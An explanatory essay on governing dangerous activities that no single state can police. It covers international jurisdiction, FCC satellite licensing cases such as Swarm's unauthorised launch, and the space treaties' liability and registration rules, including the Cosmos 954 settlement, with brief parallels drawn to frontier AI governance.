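# Governing Dangerous Activities Beyond Territorial Enforcement, from Outer Space to Frontier AI

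## What is a global commons, and what does enforcement mean between states?

Some activities can harm people in countries whose governments cannot send inspectors or police to the scene. A spent rocket stage can fall on a country that had no part in the launch, and a fishing fleet on the open ocean can deplete fish stocks that other nations depend on. Since the late 1950s governments have tried to manage activities in space through treaties and international organisations, few of which can compel anyone to do anything. More recently, researchers and officials have asked whether similar institutions could govern frontier AI.

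Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write, program and work through problems in many fields. A model at the frontier one year has usually fallen behind it the next. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run these models. Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic operation.

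### Sovereignty and the places outside it

Sovereignty is supreme authority over a territory. The state that holds it makes the law there, to the exclusion of other states. When the arbitrator Max Huber settled a dispute between the Netherlands and the United States over the island of Palmas in 1928, he took a state's exclusive competence over its own territory as the starting point for most questions between nations (quoted in Kamminga 2020, *Extraterritoriality*, Max Planck Encyclopedia of Public International Law). Territory includes land, internal waters, the strip of territorial sea along the coast, and the airspace above all of it (Oxman 2007, *Jurisdiction of States*, in the same encyclopedia).

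A global commons is an area or resource outside every state's sovereignty. *Managing the Global Commons* (Schrijver 2016) lists the high seas, the deep seabed, outer space with the Moon and other celestial bodies, and the two polar regions. Under Article 89 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), no state may validly subject any part of the high seas to its sovereignty. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty contains a similar ban. The definition fits Antarctica less well, because states have claimed most of the land and have frozen those claims without giving them up.

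Many people use the term more loosely. The UN Environment Programme's one-line glossary entry, *Global commons*, covers "natural un-owned assets" such as the atmosphere and the oceans, although a substantial part of both lies inside national airspace and territorial waters. Schrijver mentions the argument that the climate, seeds and even sunshine should be included because everyone depends on them, but sets that wider usage aside.

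The looseness of the term has had political consequences. Goehring (2021), in *Why Isn't Outer Space a Global Commons?*, finds no authoritative definition and two rival uses. Soldiers and diplomats tend to mean a place that every nation may enter and use. In economic discussions the term often means something closer to common property, with shared ownership, collective management and perhaps a duty to share the proceeds. Both uses can apply to the same stretch of ocean, since the high seas are open to all ships and the seabed below them is, under UNCLOS, the "common heritage of mankind". In January 2020 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, was still calling outer space a global commons. In April President Trump signed Executive Order 13914 (Federal Register, 2020), under which the United States does not view space as one. Goehring, a lawyer for the US Defense Department writing in his own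 name, reads the order as rejecting shared ownership but not free access. That is persuasive, since the order concerns the right to extract and use space resources. Both camps accept that no state is sovereign in space.

### Treaties, soft law and international organisations

States have no sovereign above them, so they make law for one another mostly by agreement. The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* defines a treaty in Article 2 as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its title. Parties to a treaty in force must perform it in good faith, and under Article 27 they cannot use domestic law as an excuse for breaking it.

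A treaty generally binds only the states that are party to it. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates no obligations for a "third state", meaning one outside the treaty, unless that state consents. Article 35 adds that the state must accept such an obligation expressly and in writing. A commentary titled *Article 34* traces the rule to the sovereignty and independence of states. If most states could bind the rest by signing a treaty, the rest would no longer be sovereign.

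The Moon Agreement of 1979 makes the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and calls for an international regime to govern mining there once it becomes feasible. Goehring counted 18 participating states in 2021. China, Russia and the United States, the three states most prominent in space, were not among them, so the agreement places no duty on them. According to *Beyond National Jurisdiction*, a guide from the American Society of International Law, the phrase "common heritage of mankind" explains the low participation.

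Customary international law is an exception to the consent rule because it can bind a state that never signed a treaty. It grows out of what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. For example, the conventions against torture and terrorist bombings allow their parties to prosecute even nationals of countries that have not joined. Kamminga takes this as a sign that the drafters were writing down existing custom. But custom depends on a record of state practice, and there is little of that for a new activity.

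Soft law is the usual name for guidelines, principles and declarations that states or agencies accept without a legal duty to obey them. It sometimes becomes binding later. In 1970 the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution declaring the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind, and in 1982 negotiators put the same principle into Article 136 of UNCLOS, which binds the treaty's parties.

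In the Vienna Convention, an international organisation means an intergovernmental one. Its members are states, and it has only the powers they have given it. The term covers the International Seabed Authority, which administers the minerals of the deep seabed under UNCLOS, but not non-governmental organisations such as Greenpeace.

### Making rules and enforcing them

Jurisdiction is a state's lawful power to make rules and apply them. Ryngaert's *The concept of jurisdiction in international law* treats it as an aspect of sovereignty. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules for persons or conduct, sometimes including conduct abroad. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel obedience, for example by arrest, search or seizure. Oxman also distinguishes the power of courts to hear a case, which in criminal matters mostly coincides with the power to prescribe.

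The leading case is the *Lotus*, decided in 1927 by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice. The *Lotus*, a French ship, had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing Turkish nationals, and France objected when Turkey put a Frenchman on trial. The court found for Turkey on its president's casting vote. On enforcement, it held that no state may exercise its power in any form on another's territory unless a treaty or custom permits it. But it left states wide discretion over prescription, the application of their laws to events abroad.

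Lawyers still disagree about how generous. Oxman leaves open whether a state needs a recognised basis for its claim or merely the absence of a prohibition. Kamminga thinks that the practice of states has settled the matter in favour of the stricter view. The difference is smaller than it looks, because Oxman too expects a state to show some real link between itself and what it wants to regulate. The accepted links are these:

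- Territory: a state may regulate everyone inside its borders, as when France tries a foreign tourist for a theft in Paris.
- Nationality: a state may regulate its own citizens and companies anywhere, as when it prosecutes a citizen at home for abusing children abroad.
- Registration: a state has jurisdiction over the ships, aircraft and spacecraft on its register, so Panamanian law covers a crime aboard a Panamanian ship in mid-ocean.
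- Effects: a state may regulate foreign conduct with substantial effects on its territory, as when the EU applies its competition law to a cartel that foreign firms formed abroad and operate in Europe.
- Protection: a state may punish foreigners abroad who attack its essential interests, for example by counterfeiting its currency.
- Universality: any state may try certain crimes that all states condemn, whoever committed them and wherever, piracy being the oldest example.

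Lists of the bases for jurisdiction vary. ASIL treats effects as part of the territorial principle and adds the nationality of the victim, a basis that was long controversial but has become more accepted through treaties against terrorism. Kamminga warns against reading any such list as automatic permission to exercise jurisdiction, since governments pick whichever principle suits them. The United States favours the effects principle, which generally supports its commercial policies, and dislikes universality, which could put its officials before foreign courts.

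Governments often claim jurisdiction over conduct that takes place entirely abroad on the basis of its effects within their own territory. In 2000 a Paris court ordered the American company Yahoo to take steps to prevent the sale of Nazi merchandise on its auction site, although the site's servers were in the United States and its users were mainly American. Oxman worries about such rulings because material on the internet can affect every country at once. If each country applied its own law on that basis, each could suppress what the others permit. Governments that object to the application of foreign law to their companies can pass blocking statutes, which forbid those companies to comply. The EU adopted one in 1996, after the US Congress voted to penalise foreign firms that dealt in property expropriated by Cuba.

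The law is much more settled on enforcement abroad, which Kamminga calls "absolutely unlawful" without the host state's consent. States occasionally do it anyway. Israeli agents abducted Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, from Argentina in 1960, and an Israeli court tried him despite the abduction. French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in New Zealand in 1985, killing one person, and France later apologised and paid compensation. States can do far more with consent. The Netherlands, for example, let a Scottish court sit on Dutch soil to try two Libyans for the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie. If a state's law covers a foreigner but its police cannot reach him, the state usually has to wait until he travels, until he puts assets where it can seize them, or until the government where he lives agrees to hand him over.

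### What "lacking territorial enforcement" can mean

The phrase can describe quite different situations. In one, the activity takes place on nobody's territory. In November 1988 the oil tanker *Odyssey* broke apart in the North Atlantic, causing one of the largest oil spills in history. The oil stayed on the high seas, and no state mounted a response. Law still applies in such places, because the state where a ship is registered keeps jurisdiction over it. But other states have no territory there on which to make arrests, and they need consent to board a ship except in a few cases such as piracy.

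In other cases, the activity takes place on one state's territory and injures people in another, which Oxman calls the most common problem of a territorial system. The host state has police and could stop the activity, but its government may see no reason to act. The injured state can pass a law under the effects principle, and its courts may convict, but it cannot send police across the border. Most of the data centres behind frontier AI fall into this category, unlike satellites in orbit.

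The weakness may also lie in the international body, which typically has no territory or police, and often no court. The International Whaling Commission banned commercial whaling from 1986, and Schrijver names Canada, Iceland, Norway and Japan as countries that tried to get round the ban. The commission had no coastguard to stop them. Australia, joined by New Zealand, instead took Japan to the International Court of Justice, which in 2014 ordered Japan to halt its so-called scientific whaling near Antarctica. The court has no police either. Even UN peacekeepers, who carry weapons, deploy with the consent of the state that receives them.

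These problems can overlap. Whaling on the high seas, for example, happens where no state owns the territory, and the international body that oversees it cannot compel anyone to comply. The remedies still differ. On the open ocean or in orbit, other states need to persuade the government that registered the ship or spacecraft, whereas if harm crosses a border, they need to persuade the government of the country where the activity takes place. An international body without police can do little unless its members act on its behalf.

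### Coordination problems and cooperation problems

The absence of police matters more when someone can gain by breaking a rule. In a coordination problem, everyone gains by following the same rule, and nobody gains by departing from it alone. For example, two ships that meet head-on will pass safely if both turn to starboard or both turn to port. Once one captain turns to starboard, the other can avoid a collision only by doing the same. Making such a rule widely known matters far more than policing it. Agreeing on the rule can still be hard, because the parties may prefer different ones.

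In a cooperation problem, each party gains by cheating, although all would be better off if all complied. Suppose two countries fish the same stock. If both hold back, each earns 3; if both overfish, each earns 2. If only one overfishes, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. Each country therefore does better by overfishing, whatever it expects the other to do. It earns 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the other overfishes. So both overfish and earn 2 each, although they could have earned 3 each by holding back.

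Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist who defended the freedom of the seas in *Mare Liberum* (1609), thought the ocean could not pose this problem because one user always left enough for the next. Schrijver writes that ships in Grotius's day left only a track in the water. Modern fleets have over-exploited many high-seas stocks despite many fisheries treaties.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin, whose argument Goehring recounts, saw two ways to prevent such overuse: turn the resource into private property, or put a public regulator in charge. Both are difficult in a global commons, because no sovereign exists to issue the titles or employ the regulator. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that the users of a resource can sometimes sustain it by making and policing their own rules. But much of her evidence came from villages, fishing grounds and irrigation systems, where people knew their neighbours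 and could watch them, and this approach is harder for rival states.

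## Why can one country's law not fully govern activity in orbit?

A company that wants to fly a commercial satellite needs permission from one country's regulator. In the United States, this is usually the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has authority over private satellites because they use radio. National licensing cannot fully govern activity in orbit, however, because no state may legislate for orbit as though it were its territory. Jurisdiction over a spacecraft therefore depends on its operator or the register that lists it, which gives operators some choice of regulator. Many of the people whom a spacecraft can harm also live in countries that had no part in approving it.

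### Law that follows people, not places

A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth roughly every 90 minutes, passing over many countries. If each country could apply its own law overhead, as it can in its airspace, an operator would need permission from them all. The Outer Space Treaty's ban on "national appropriation" prevents this, but it also means that no country can pass a law binding everyone who uses a given orbit.

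In 2015 the US Congress gave American citizens the right to own and sell resources they extract in space, and Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, reports that some states and legal scholars consider such laws incompatible with the Outer Space Treaty, while the two governments deny that extraction amounts to national appropriation. Even if the two governments are right, the American law can settle a dispute between two American miners but would not bind a Chinese company digging at the same site on the Moon.

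Some lawyers hope that customary international law will cover what national law cannot. In 2020 NASA awarded contracts to the Japanese company ispace and its Luxembourg subsidiary to collect and sell lunar soil, and supporters of extraction cite such deals as evidence of an emerging rule. Sandler finds the basis for that rule narrow and contested, and doubts that major powers would accept it as binding when it conflicted with their interests.

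### Choosing a regulator

The Outer Space Treaty obliges governments to authorise and supervise their private operators, but each government writes its own rules. Von der Dunk (2015) observed in *Effective Exercise of ‘In-Space Jurisdiction’* that other countries with dedicated space laws had generally started from a single framework act, whereas the United States relied on separate statutes for separate activities, with gaps between them. The Federal Aviation Administration licensed launches and re-entries and the Federal Communications Commission licensed radio use, but no agency had a clear mandate over activities such as asteroid mining.

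A company can incorporate in one country, buy a launch from another and put its ground stations in a third. In an advisory described in *FCC Issues Warning in Wake of Swarm's Unauthorized Launch* (Henry, 2018), the FCC acknowledged that operators commonly consider other jurisdictions early in a project. But it told launch firms to be careful with customers who looked for an "alternative regulatory home" shortly before launch.

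Regulators want to attract operators. In July 2026 the FCC adopted *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), an order that replaced its old satellite rules with a new set called Part 100. In its news release the FCC promised that the United States would remain the best place to "build, operate, and license" space systems. According to Mondaq's *Ground Control To Major Reform* (2026), the agency now presumes that applications that comply with its rules serve the public interest. The same overhaul makes operators share data on where their satellites are heading, so the FCC has not necessarily traded safety for business. Still, an agency that wants to keep its operators has a reason to hesitate over any costly rule that other countries do not impose.

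Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, made the best-known attempt to get round a regulator. It wanted to fly four small communications satellites, but the FCC refused permission in December 2017. Each satellite measured less than 10 centimetres in one of its three dimensions, which made it too small for the US Space Surveillance Network to detect routinely, according to ARRL's *Launch of “SpaceBEEs” Unauthorized, FCC Tells California Technology Developer*. The Los Angeles Times' *Don’t launch these tiny satellites, the FCC said* (2018) explained the concern that nobody could then be sure of keeping the satellites clear of other spacecraft.

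In January 2018 Swarm launched the satellites anyway, on an Indian rocket. It admitted this only after the agency had found out, according to the FCC's *In the Matter of Swarm Technologies, Inc* (2018). Swarm had gone without a regulator rather than choosing another one. The FCC had no inspectors at the Indian launch site, and Spaceflight Industries, the firm that booked the satellites on to the rocket, had not stopped them. Spaceflight's president later conceded that the firm's checks left room for improvement. Three months after the launch, the FCC's advisory warned launch firms that they might have to take an unlicensed satellite off the rocket, in effect asking them to act as gatekeepers.

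The FCC had far more power over what Swarm wanted to do next. It told Swarm by email on 7 March 2018 that it was suspending another of the company's authorisations while it considered whether Swarm was fit to hold a licence at all (Serafini, 2018, *STA 0026-EX-ST-2018 Grant Set Aside*). Swarm also had equipment on American soil. It had exchanged signals with the satellites through ground stations in the state of Georgia for more than a week, according to TelecomLead's *Swarm to pay $900,000 fine for launching satellites*.

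Swarm settled in December 2018, admitting the violations and agreeing to pay $900,000 and follow a five-year compliance plan. By then it had launched three more satellites, this time with the FCC's permission (Fortune, 2018). The commissioners had rejected a lower penalty negotiated by their staff. Commissioner Michael O'Rielly still thought the final penalty was probably too small to deter anyone, and he expected the bad press to be a stronger deterrent (*Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly*).

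No penalty could bring the satellites back. The FCC had refused Swarm a licence because the satellites would be hard to track, but in August 2018 it gave the company temporary permission to communicate with them solely to collect orbital and tracking data.

The case is weak evidence that operators can escape regulation by moving abroad, because Swarm kept strong ties to the United States. It was an American company with American ground stations that wanted to serve American customers, and each of these ties gave the FCC leverage over it. The FCC could have done little to a foreign company with none of them. The case does show that a refusal in one country need not prevent a launch from another.

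### Harm to people who had no say

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear warhead about 400 kilometres above Johnston Island in the Pacific. The test, Starfish Prime, was meant to show how such explosions affect missiles and communications. Its electromagnetic pulse put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. The Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion, forming an artificial radiation belt that lasted for years and damaged the solar cells and electronics of several satellites.

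One of them was Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite, which the United States had launched that April. Another was AT&T's Telstar 1, which was launched the day after the explosion and failed within months. Isnardi (2020), in *Problems with Enforcing International Space Law on Private Actors*, counts Telstar 1 as the first privately sponsored space launch. Soviet high-altitude tests that autumn added to the radiation, so Starfish Prime was not the only cause of Telstar's failure. Neither AT&T nor any British agency had approved the American test.

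In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Starfish Prime was only part of the reason for the treaty, because the public worried much more about radioactive fallout from tests in the atmosphere. France and China did not join, and both tested in the atmosphere for years afterward.

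Project West Ford did less damage but caused a longer argument about consent. The American military wanted a way to send radio messages round the world if an enemy cut its undersea cables or disrupted the upper atmosphere. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed bouncing the signals off a belt of fine copper needles, each less than two centimetres long. The first release, in October 1961, failed because the needles did not disperse. A second release in May 1963 put hundreds of millions of them into orbit more than 3,000 kilometres up.

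Astronomers in Britain and elsewhere protested that the belt could interfere with optical and radio telescopes, and that one country had no right to alter the sky for everyone. The Soviet government also objected. The needles worked as a reflector for a time, and they interfered with astronomy much less than astronomers had feared. Most of the needles fell back to Earth within a few years, although some clumps stayed in orbit for decades.

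Lawyers commonly link the West Ford episode to Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty. Under that article, a state must consult internationally before it or its nationals carry out an activity or experiment that it has reason to believe could cause harmful interference with others' space activities. The state planning the experiment first judges whether harm is likely. Astronomers who objected to a similar experiment could ask their own government to request consultations, but the launching state's only duty would be to consult, and it could then proceed despite their objections.

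Both experiments were Cold War government projects, so they cannot show how commercial licensing treats outsiders. The record of commercial licensing is somewhat better. The FCC considers whether a licence would serve the public interest, and under Part 100 it gives 15 days' public notice, during which opponents can file petitions. However, foreign governments get no vote, even if their satellites use the same orbits. American objectors have also lost ground. In September 2026 the commission voted to exempt satellite licensing from review under the National Environmental Policy Act, according to SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026). The act requires federal agencies to consider environmental harm before approving a project.

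Commercial operators can also harm other countries' interests without causing a collision. Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026), in *Outsourcing the final frontier*, note that SpaceX has close to 10,000 satellites in orbit and plans 42,000. These take up low orbits and radio frequencies that later entrants would need, even without counting speculative filings for satellites that may never fly. Countries that start space programmes later have no say when the United States licenses these satellites.

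### How much national licensing already does

National licensing does, however, govern most commercial activity in orbit, and most companies obey it. When Swarm launched without permission, industry analysts told the Los Angeles Times that it might be the first company in the United States to operate a satellite without the FCC's approval.

The launch market is also very concentrated. By Marcuzzi and Terzi's calculation, SpaceX carried close to 80 per cent of the mass sent into orbit worldwide in 2025. One government, that of the United States, therefore has jurisdiction over the company that launches most of this mass, and a condition in an American licence can have more effect than a resolution signed by a hundred countries that launch no rockets.

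Private insurers also have some interest in how launch companies behave, because American law requires licensed companies to carry liability insurance or show that they can pay claims. But this requirement mainly concerns damage from launch or re-entry, and does much less about a satellite that drifts through a crowded orbit for years after its operator has lost control of it.

The FCC can also influence foreign operators that want access to the American market. A satellite with a foreign licence can fly over the United States without the FCC's permission, but it needs ground equipment to serve customers there, and the FCC licenses that equipment. LeoSat, for example, planned a satellite system under a foreign licence. When the FCC dealt with a request from the company in 2018, the agency made clear that LeoSat would also need approval for its ground stations before offering services in the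 United States.

Operators still benefit from holding a foreign licence. TechFreedom (2026), an American think tank, complained that market access let these operators avoid the full licensing process, and urged the FCC to restrict the practice. Part 100 now subjects market access to extra scrutiny, and foreign-licensed satellites serving the United States must share the same orbital data as American ones.

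Other large markets can also set conditions on market access, and conditions meant to make foreign satellites safer may end up protecting domestic companies from foreign competition. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), which favours open access, sees the EU Space Act as part of a trend towards restricting American satellite operators. It argues that American openness loses value if Europe does not reciprocate.

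The FCC's five-year rule shows what market access can achieve. The accepted guideline had long let satellites stay in low Earth orbit for up to 25 years after their missions ended. In 2022 the FCC said that leaving them to come down over decades was "no longer sustainable" and cut the limit to five years. The rule covers satellites that end their missions in, or pass through, the region below 2,000 kilometres and whose operators plan to let them burn up in an uncontrolled re-entry (Federal Register, 2024). It required operators to remove these satellites from orbit as soon as practicable within that limit.

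According to the FCC's *Satellite Licensing and Enforcement Involving Non-Governmental Entities*, the limit applied to satellites launched after 29 September 2024, and the agency's debris rules covered foreign operators seeking access to the American market as well as its own licensees. The FCC therefore tightened the standard for part of the foreign industry without a treaty, which governments would probably have taken longer to negotiate.

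### Where its reach ends

Enforcement can come too late to remove the danger. DISH, an American broadcaster, had FCC authorisation for EchoStar-7, a satellite in geostationary orbit, where satellites stay above the same point on the equator. The company had committed to keeping enough fuel to raise the satellite at least 300 kilometres above that orbit at the end of its life. In 2022 it told the FCC that the satellite was running low on fuel, and it eventually raised EchoStar-7 only 122 kilometres above the orbit.

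In 2023 DISH admitted the violation, paid $150,000 and accepted a compliance plan. The satellite is now uncontrolled, and the FCC does not consider it feasible to move or refuel it. The agency describes the risk from one such satellite as relatively small, but warns that the risks accumulate with each failure. The three satellite cases in the FCC's account brought in $1.15 million, including $100,000 that L3Harris paid in a 2019 settlement over transmissions on an unauthorised frequency. That is a minor expense for a large company, and the threat of losing future licences probably matters more.

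That threat has no force against an operator that needs neither an American licence nor American customers. The state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation held 93 per cent of its domestic market in 2025, according to Marcuzzi and Terzi, so it has plenty of business outside the FCC's control. Nor does the FCC license the American government's own satellites. Its rules would not have covered the two most troubling experiments of the 1960s, although both were American.

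A government with full authority over an operator may not want to use that authority. Marcuzzi and Terzi compare today's launch companies with the East India Companies, to which European states gave monopolies and powers of government overseas. Governments came to depend on those companies and tended to reform them only after a crisis. The United States likewise relies on SpaceX for military launches and for its race with China to the Moon, so restraining the company would also hurt the government. The comparison is loose, since SpaceX governs no territory and raises no army, but governments clearly have an incentive to go easy on a national champion. Marcuzzi and Terzi suggest that the same may apply to AI companies.

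Isnardi proposes strengthening national space laws and creating an international regulator and court with authority over private operators. The five-year rule shows that stronger national laws are feasible. But the regulator and court would involve supranational supervision, which Sandler judges no spacefaring nation would accept for its activities.

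## How does space law make governments answer for private operators?

A private company cannot join the Outer Space Treaty and has no duties under it. The treaty makes governments answer for what their companies do in space, and leaves it to those governments to control the companies. Two later agreements, the Liability Convention of 1972 and the Registration Convention of 1975, add more detailed rules. A United Nations committee drafted all three.

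### The bargain over private companies

In 1962 the Soviet government proposed reserving space activities "solely and exclusively" for states (Montgomery 2018, *US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity*). It opposed private enterprise on principle, especially in a field with such military importance. The United States wanted to keep space open to companies, and in December 1962 its delegation proposed a different safeguard, under which a government would bear responsibility for a launch and pay for any damage the vehicle caused on the ground or in the air.

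The two sides settled on what von der Dunk (2011), in *The Origins of Authorisation*, calls "private activity but public responsibility". The UN General Assembly put the compromise into a declaration in December 1963, and the drafters of the Outer Space Treaty copied it almost word for word into Article VI. The Soviet Union gave up its proposed ban on private activity, and in return a government would always be accountable for what private operators did. The two sides probably agreed more easily because neither expected private companies to operate independently in space for some time. Even the United States had given satellite communications to Comsat, a monopoly its government had set up.

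Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, states bear international responsibility for "national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out (United Nations, 2002). States must also ensure that these activities comply with the treaty. Private activities "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party".

Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, a company's breach counts as the state's own. This goes well beyond ordinary international law, which usually makes a government answer for a private company only if the government failed to take reasonable care to prevent the harm. If a company put a nuclear weapon into orbit, which Article IV forbids, its government would have broken the treaty however careful its regulators had been. A similar rule for AI would make a developer's home state answerable for the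 developer's conduct.

### Liability, jurisdiction and consultation

Articles VII to IX give the states behind a space activity further duties and powers. Article VII makes a state liable for damage that its space objects cause to other parties or their citizens. Liability here means a duty to pay, and it can arise even when nobody has broken a rule, such as when a properly licensed satellite falls on someone's house.

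Under the later conventions, a country is a launching state if it launches an object, procures the launch (arranges for someone else to carry it out), or provides the territory or facility for the launch. One satellite can therefore have several launching states.

Article VIII gives governments some legal power to match these burdens by granting each state "jurisdiction and control" over the spacecraft on its register.

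Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to act with "due regard" to the interests of other parties. It also requires them to consult, a duty that lawyers connect with Project West Ford. The Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* describes this duty as firm but short of a veto.

### The Liability Convention

The Liability Convention sets different standards for damage on Earth and damage in space. If a space object causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, the launching state is absolutely liable. The victim's government must show that the object caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The launching state can avoid payment only to the extent that the claimant's side caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence. It loses that defence if its own activity broke international law.

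People on the ground take no part in a launch and cannot investigate it, so the strict rule makes sense for them. When one country's satellite damages another's in orbit, the launching state pays only if the damage was its fault or the fault of "persons for whom it is responsible", a phrase that can cover private operators. The convention does not define fault. A claimant would have to prove carelessness hundreds of kilometres up, probably using the other operator's records.

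When launching states act together, the victim may recover full compensation from any of them, and the state that pays can seek contributions from the others. If one of the Swarm satellites that flew on an Indian rocket in 2018 had injured someone in Kenya, Kenya could have claimed full compensation from India, because the rocket launched from Indian territory. It is less clear whether Kenya could also have claimed from the United States, because lawyers disagree about whether a private company's purchase of a launch makes its government a procuring state.

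Injured people cannot claim under the convention themselves. A government must claim for them through diplomatic channels, normally within a year of the damage. The convention does not cover damage to the launching state's own nationals, so an American whose roof is hit by an American rocket has to rely on American law.

If diplomacy produces no settlement within a year, either government can demand a claims commission. Each government appoints one member, and the two governments choose the chairman together. If they cannot agree within four months, either can ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint one. A government cannot block the proceedings by refusing to name its member, because the chairman may then decide the case alone. But the award is binding only if the parties have agreed to that. Otherwise it is a recommendation, which they must "consider in good faith". The commission publishes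 its award either way, so a government that refuses to pay cannot keep the award secret.

### What governments must register

A government can claim compensation only if it knows whose object caused the damage. The Registration Convention therefore requires launching states to keep national registers and to send information to the UN Secretary-General, who keeps a public register. If an object has several launching states, they jointly decide which one will register it.

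The registration entry for a space object must give the launching state or states, a designator or registration number, the date and place of launch, the basic parameters of the orbit and the object's "general function". The registering state must also report, as far as feasible, when the object is no longer in orbit. If a country still cannot identify an object that has damaged it, other parties must help as far as they can, especially those with tracking equipment.

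The convention requires little of governments. They supply the information after the launch, "as soon as practicable", with no fixed deadline. They can describe a satellite's general function very vaguely, and they do not have to disclose that it carries a nuclear reactor. The convention gives the UN no power to inspect a satellite or punish a false entry. Isnardi treats both the register and the claims commission as examples of how little enforcement machinery the space treaties contain.

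### Cosmos 954

The Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954, a satellite powered by a nuclear reactor, on 18 September 1977. The UN document reporting the launch appeared on 22 November. The satellite entered Canadian airspace on 24 January 1978 and broke up, scattering debris over the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan.

Canada gave its account in the statement of claim reproduced in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). The Soviet Union had given Canada no warning. On the day of the crash, the Soviet ambassador said that the reactor was designed to be completely destroyed on re-entry and that any pollution would be local and insignificant. All but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, some lethally so. Canada immediately asked for details of the reactor and repeated the request several times, but received its first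 substantial answers in notes of March and May.

Canada accepted an offer of help that the United States made within minutes of the re-entry, but declined a Soviet offer to help with the clean-up. Schwartz and Berlin (1982) suggest in *After the Fall* that Moscow may have suspected the searchers of gathering intelligence about the satellite, but they found no sign that Canada had billed for any intelligence work. The search lasted until October, with a break for the spring thaw.

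Canada presented its claim on 23 January 1979, according to *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris* (1989). This was one day before the first anniversary of the crash, just inside the Liability Convention's time limit. Canada relied mainly on absolute liability under the convention, but also cited Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty and general principles of international law, including the violation of its sovereignty.

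The main legal difficulty was the meaning of "damage". The convention defines it as death, injury or other harm to health, or loss of or damage to property. Canada was claiming the cost of finding and removing debris, not compensation for injured people or wrecked buildings. It argued that the radioactive debris had damaged property by making part of its territory unfit for use, and that the search had kept the harm from getting worse.

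Schwartz and Berlin, who had both trained at Canada's justice department, defend this reading with a hypothetical example. An army practising with landmines strays across a border and cannot say where it laid them. The neighbouring country has to sweep the whole area. Even if it finds only a few mines, all the land was unusable until the sweep was over, so the country should recover the full cost of the sweep. The argument is persuasive, since a narrower definition would penalise a government for cleaning up promptly. No tribunal ruled on it in the dispute between Canada and the Soviet Union, because the two countries settled.

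The settlement took three rounds of talks, in February, June and November 1980. The first came about a year after Canada presented its claim, roughly when it became entitled to demand a claims commission. The prospect of a commission may have encouraged the Soviet side to negotiate, but the timing could be a coincidence. The governments announced a tentative deal in November (Cohen, 1981, *Canada settles with Russia for satellite crash*) and signed it in Moscow on 2 April 1981, more than three years after the crash. The Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million "in full and final settlement", without expressly admitting liability.

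The operation had cost Canada almost C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70 and received just under half of that, or about 21 per cent of the total cost. Soviet bargaining accounts for only about C$3 million of the shortfall. Canada had left nearly C$8 million out of its claim, because it claimed only the extra costs of the operation and not, for example, the wages it would have paid its staff anyway. It also did not claim interest or the cost of American help.

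*Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris* calls it an "oversimplification" to treat the payment of half the claim as proof that the convention compensates victims poorly, as some lawyers have. The paper's reason is that the two governments also had to consider earlier lump-sum settlements, the prospect of longer talks and their wider political relations. A commission would not necessarily have served Canada better. Had Canada demanded one in January 1980, appointing the chairman could have taken six months and reaching an award another year. The award could have come after the actual settlement, and it would not have been binding without Soviet agreement.

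Canada could not force the Soviet Union to pay, so the C$3 million it received during the Cold War is some evidence that the convention mattered. But this is a single case, and an easy one. The Soviet government admitted that the debris came from its satellite, and because the satellite was state-owned, nobody had to establish which government was responsible for a private operator.

### Which government is the "appropriate" one?

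Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty does not define the "national activities" for which a state is responsible. Von der Dunk describes three readings. The first makes a state responsible for whatever its nationals, including companies, do in space. The second limits its responsibility to activities for which it is the launching state. The third makes it responsible for activities within its jurisdiction, because it has the legal means to control them. Its jurisdiction covers companies operating from its territory, its nationals anywhere and the spacecraft on its register.

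The jurisdictional reading fits the purpose of Article VI best, since there is little point in making a government answer for an operator it has no legal power to restrain. But it often makes several governments responsible at once. A company may have its headquarters in one country, its control centre in another, and a satellite registered in a third.

The duty to authorise and supervise falls on "the appropriate State Party", in the singular. The 1963 declaration had referred to "the State concerned", which more plainly meant a state that was already responsible. Because of the treaty's wording, lawyers disagree about whether only one government must issue the licence and, if so, which one. In practice, every country with a licensing law has treated itself as an appropriate state. An operator may therefore need several licences, or none if each government leaves licensing to another.

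The problem gets worse when a satellite is sold in orbit. Suppose an American company launches a satellite from Florida and later sells it to a Brazilian company, which controls it from Brazil. Under the jurisdictional reading, Brazil is responsible for the new operator, but it is not liable for damage under the convention because it had no part in the launch. The United States remains liable for as long as the satellite exists because, as von der Dunk puts it, "Once a launching state, always a launching state." The United States may also keep jurisdiction through its register, but American officials cannot enforce an order against the people who control the satellite while they are in Brazil.

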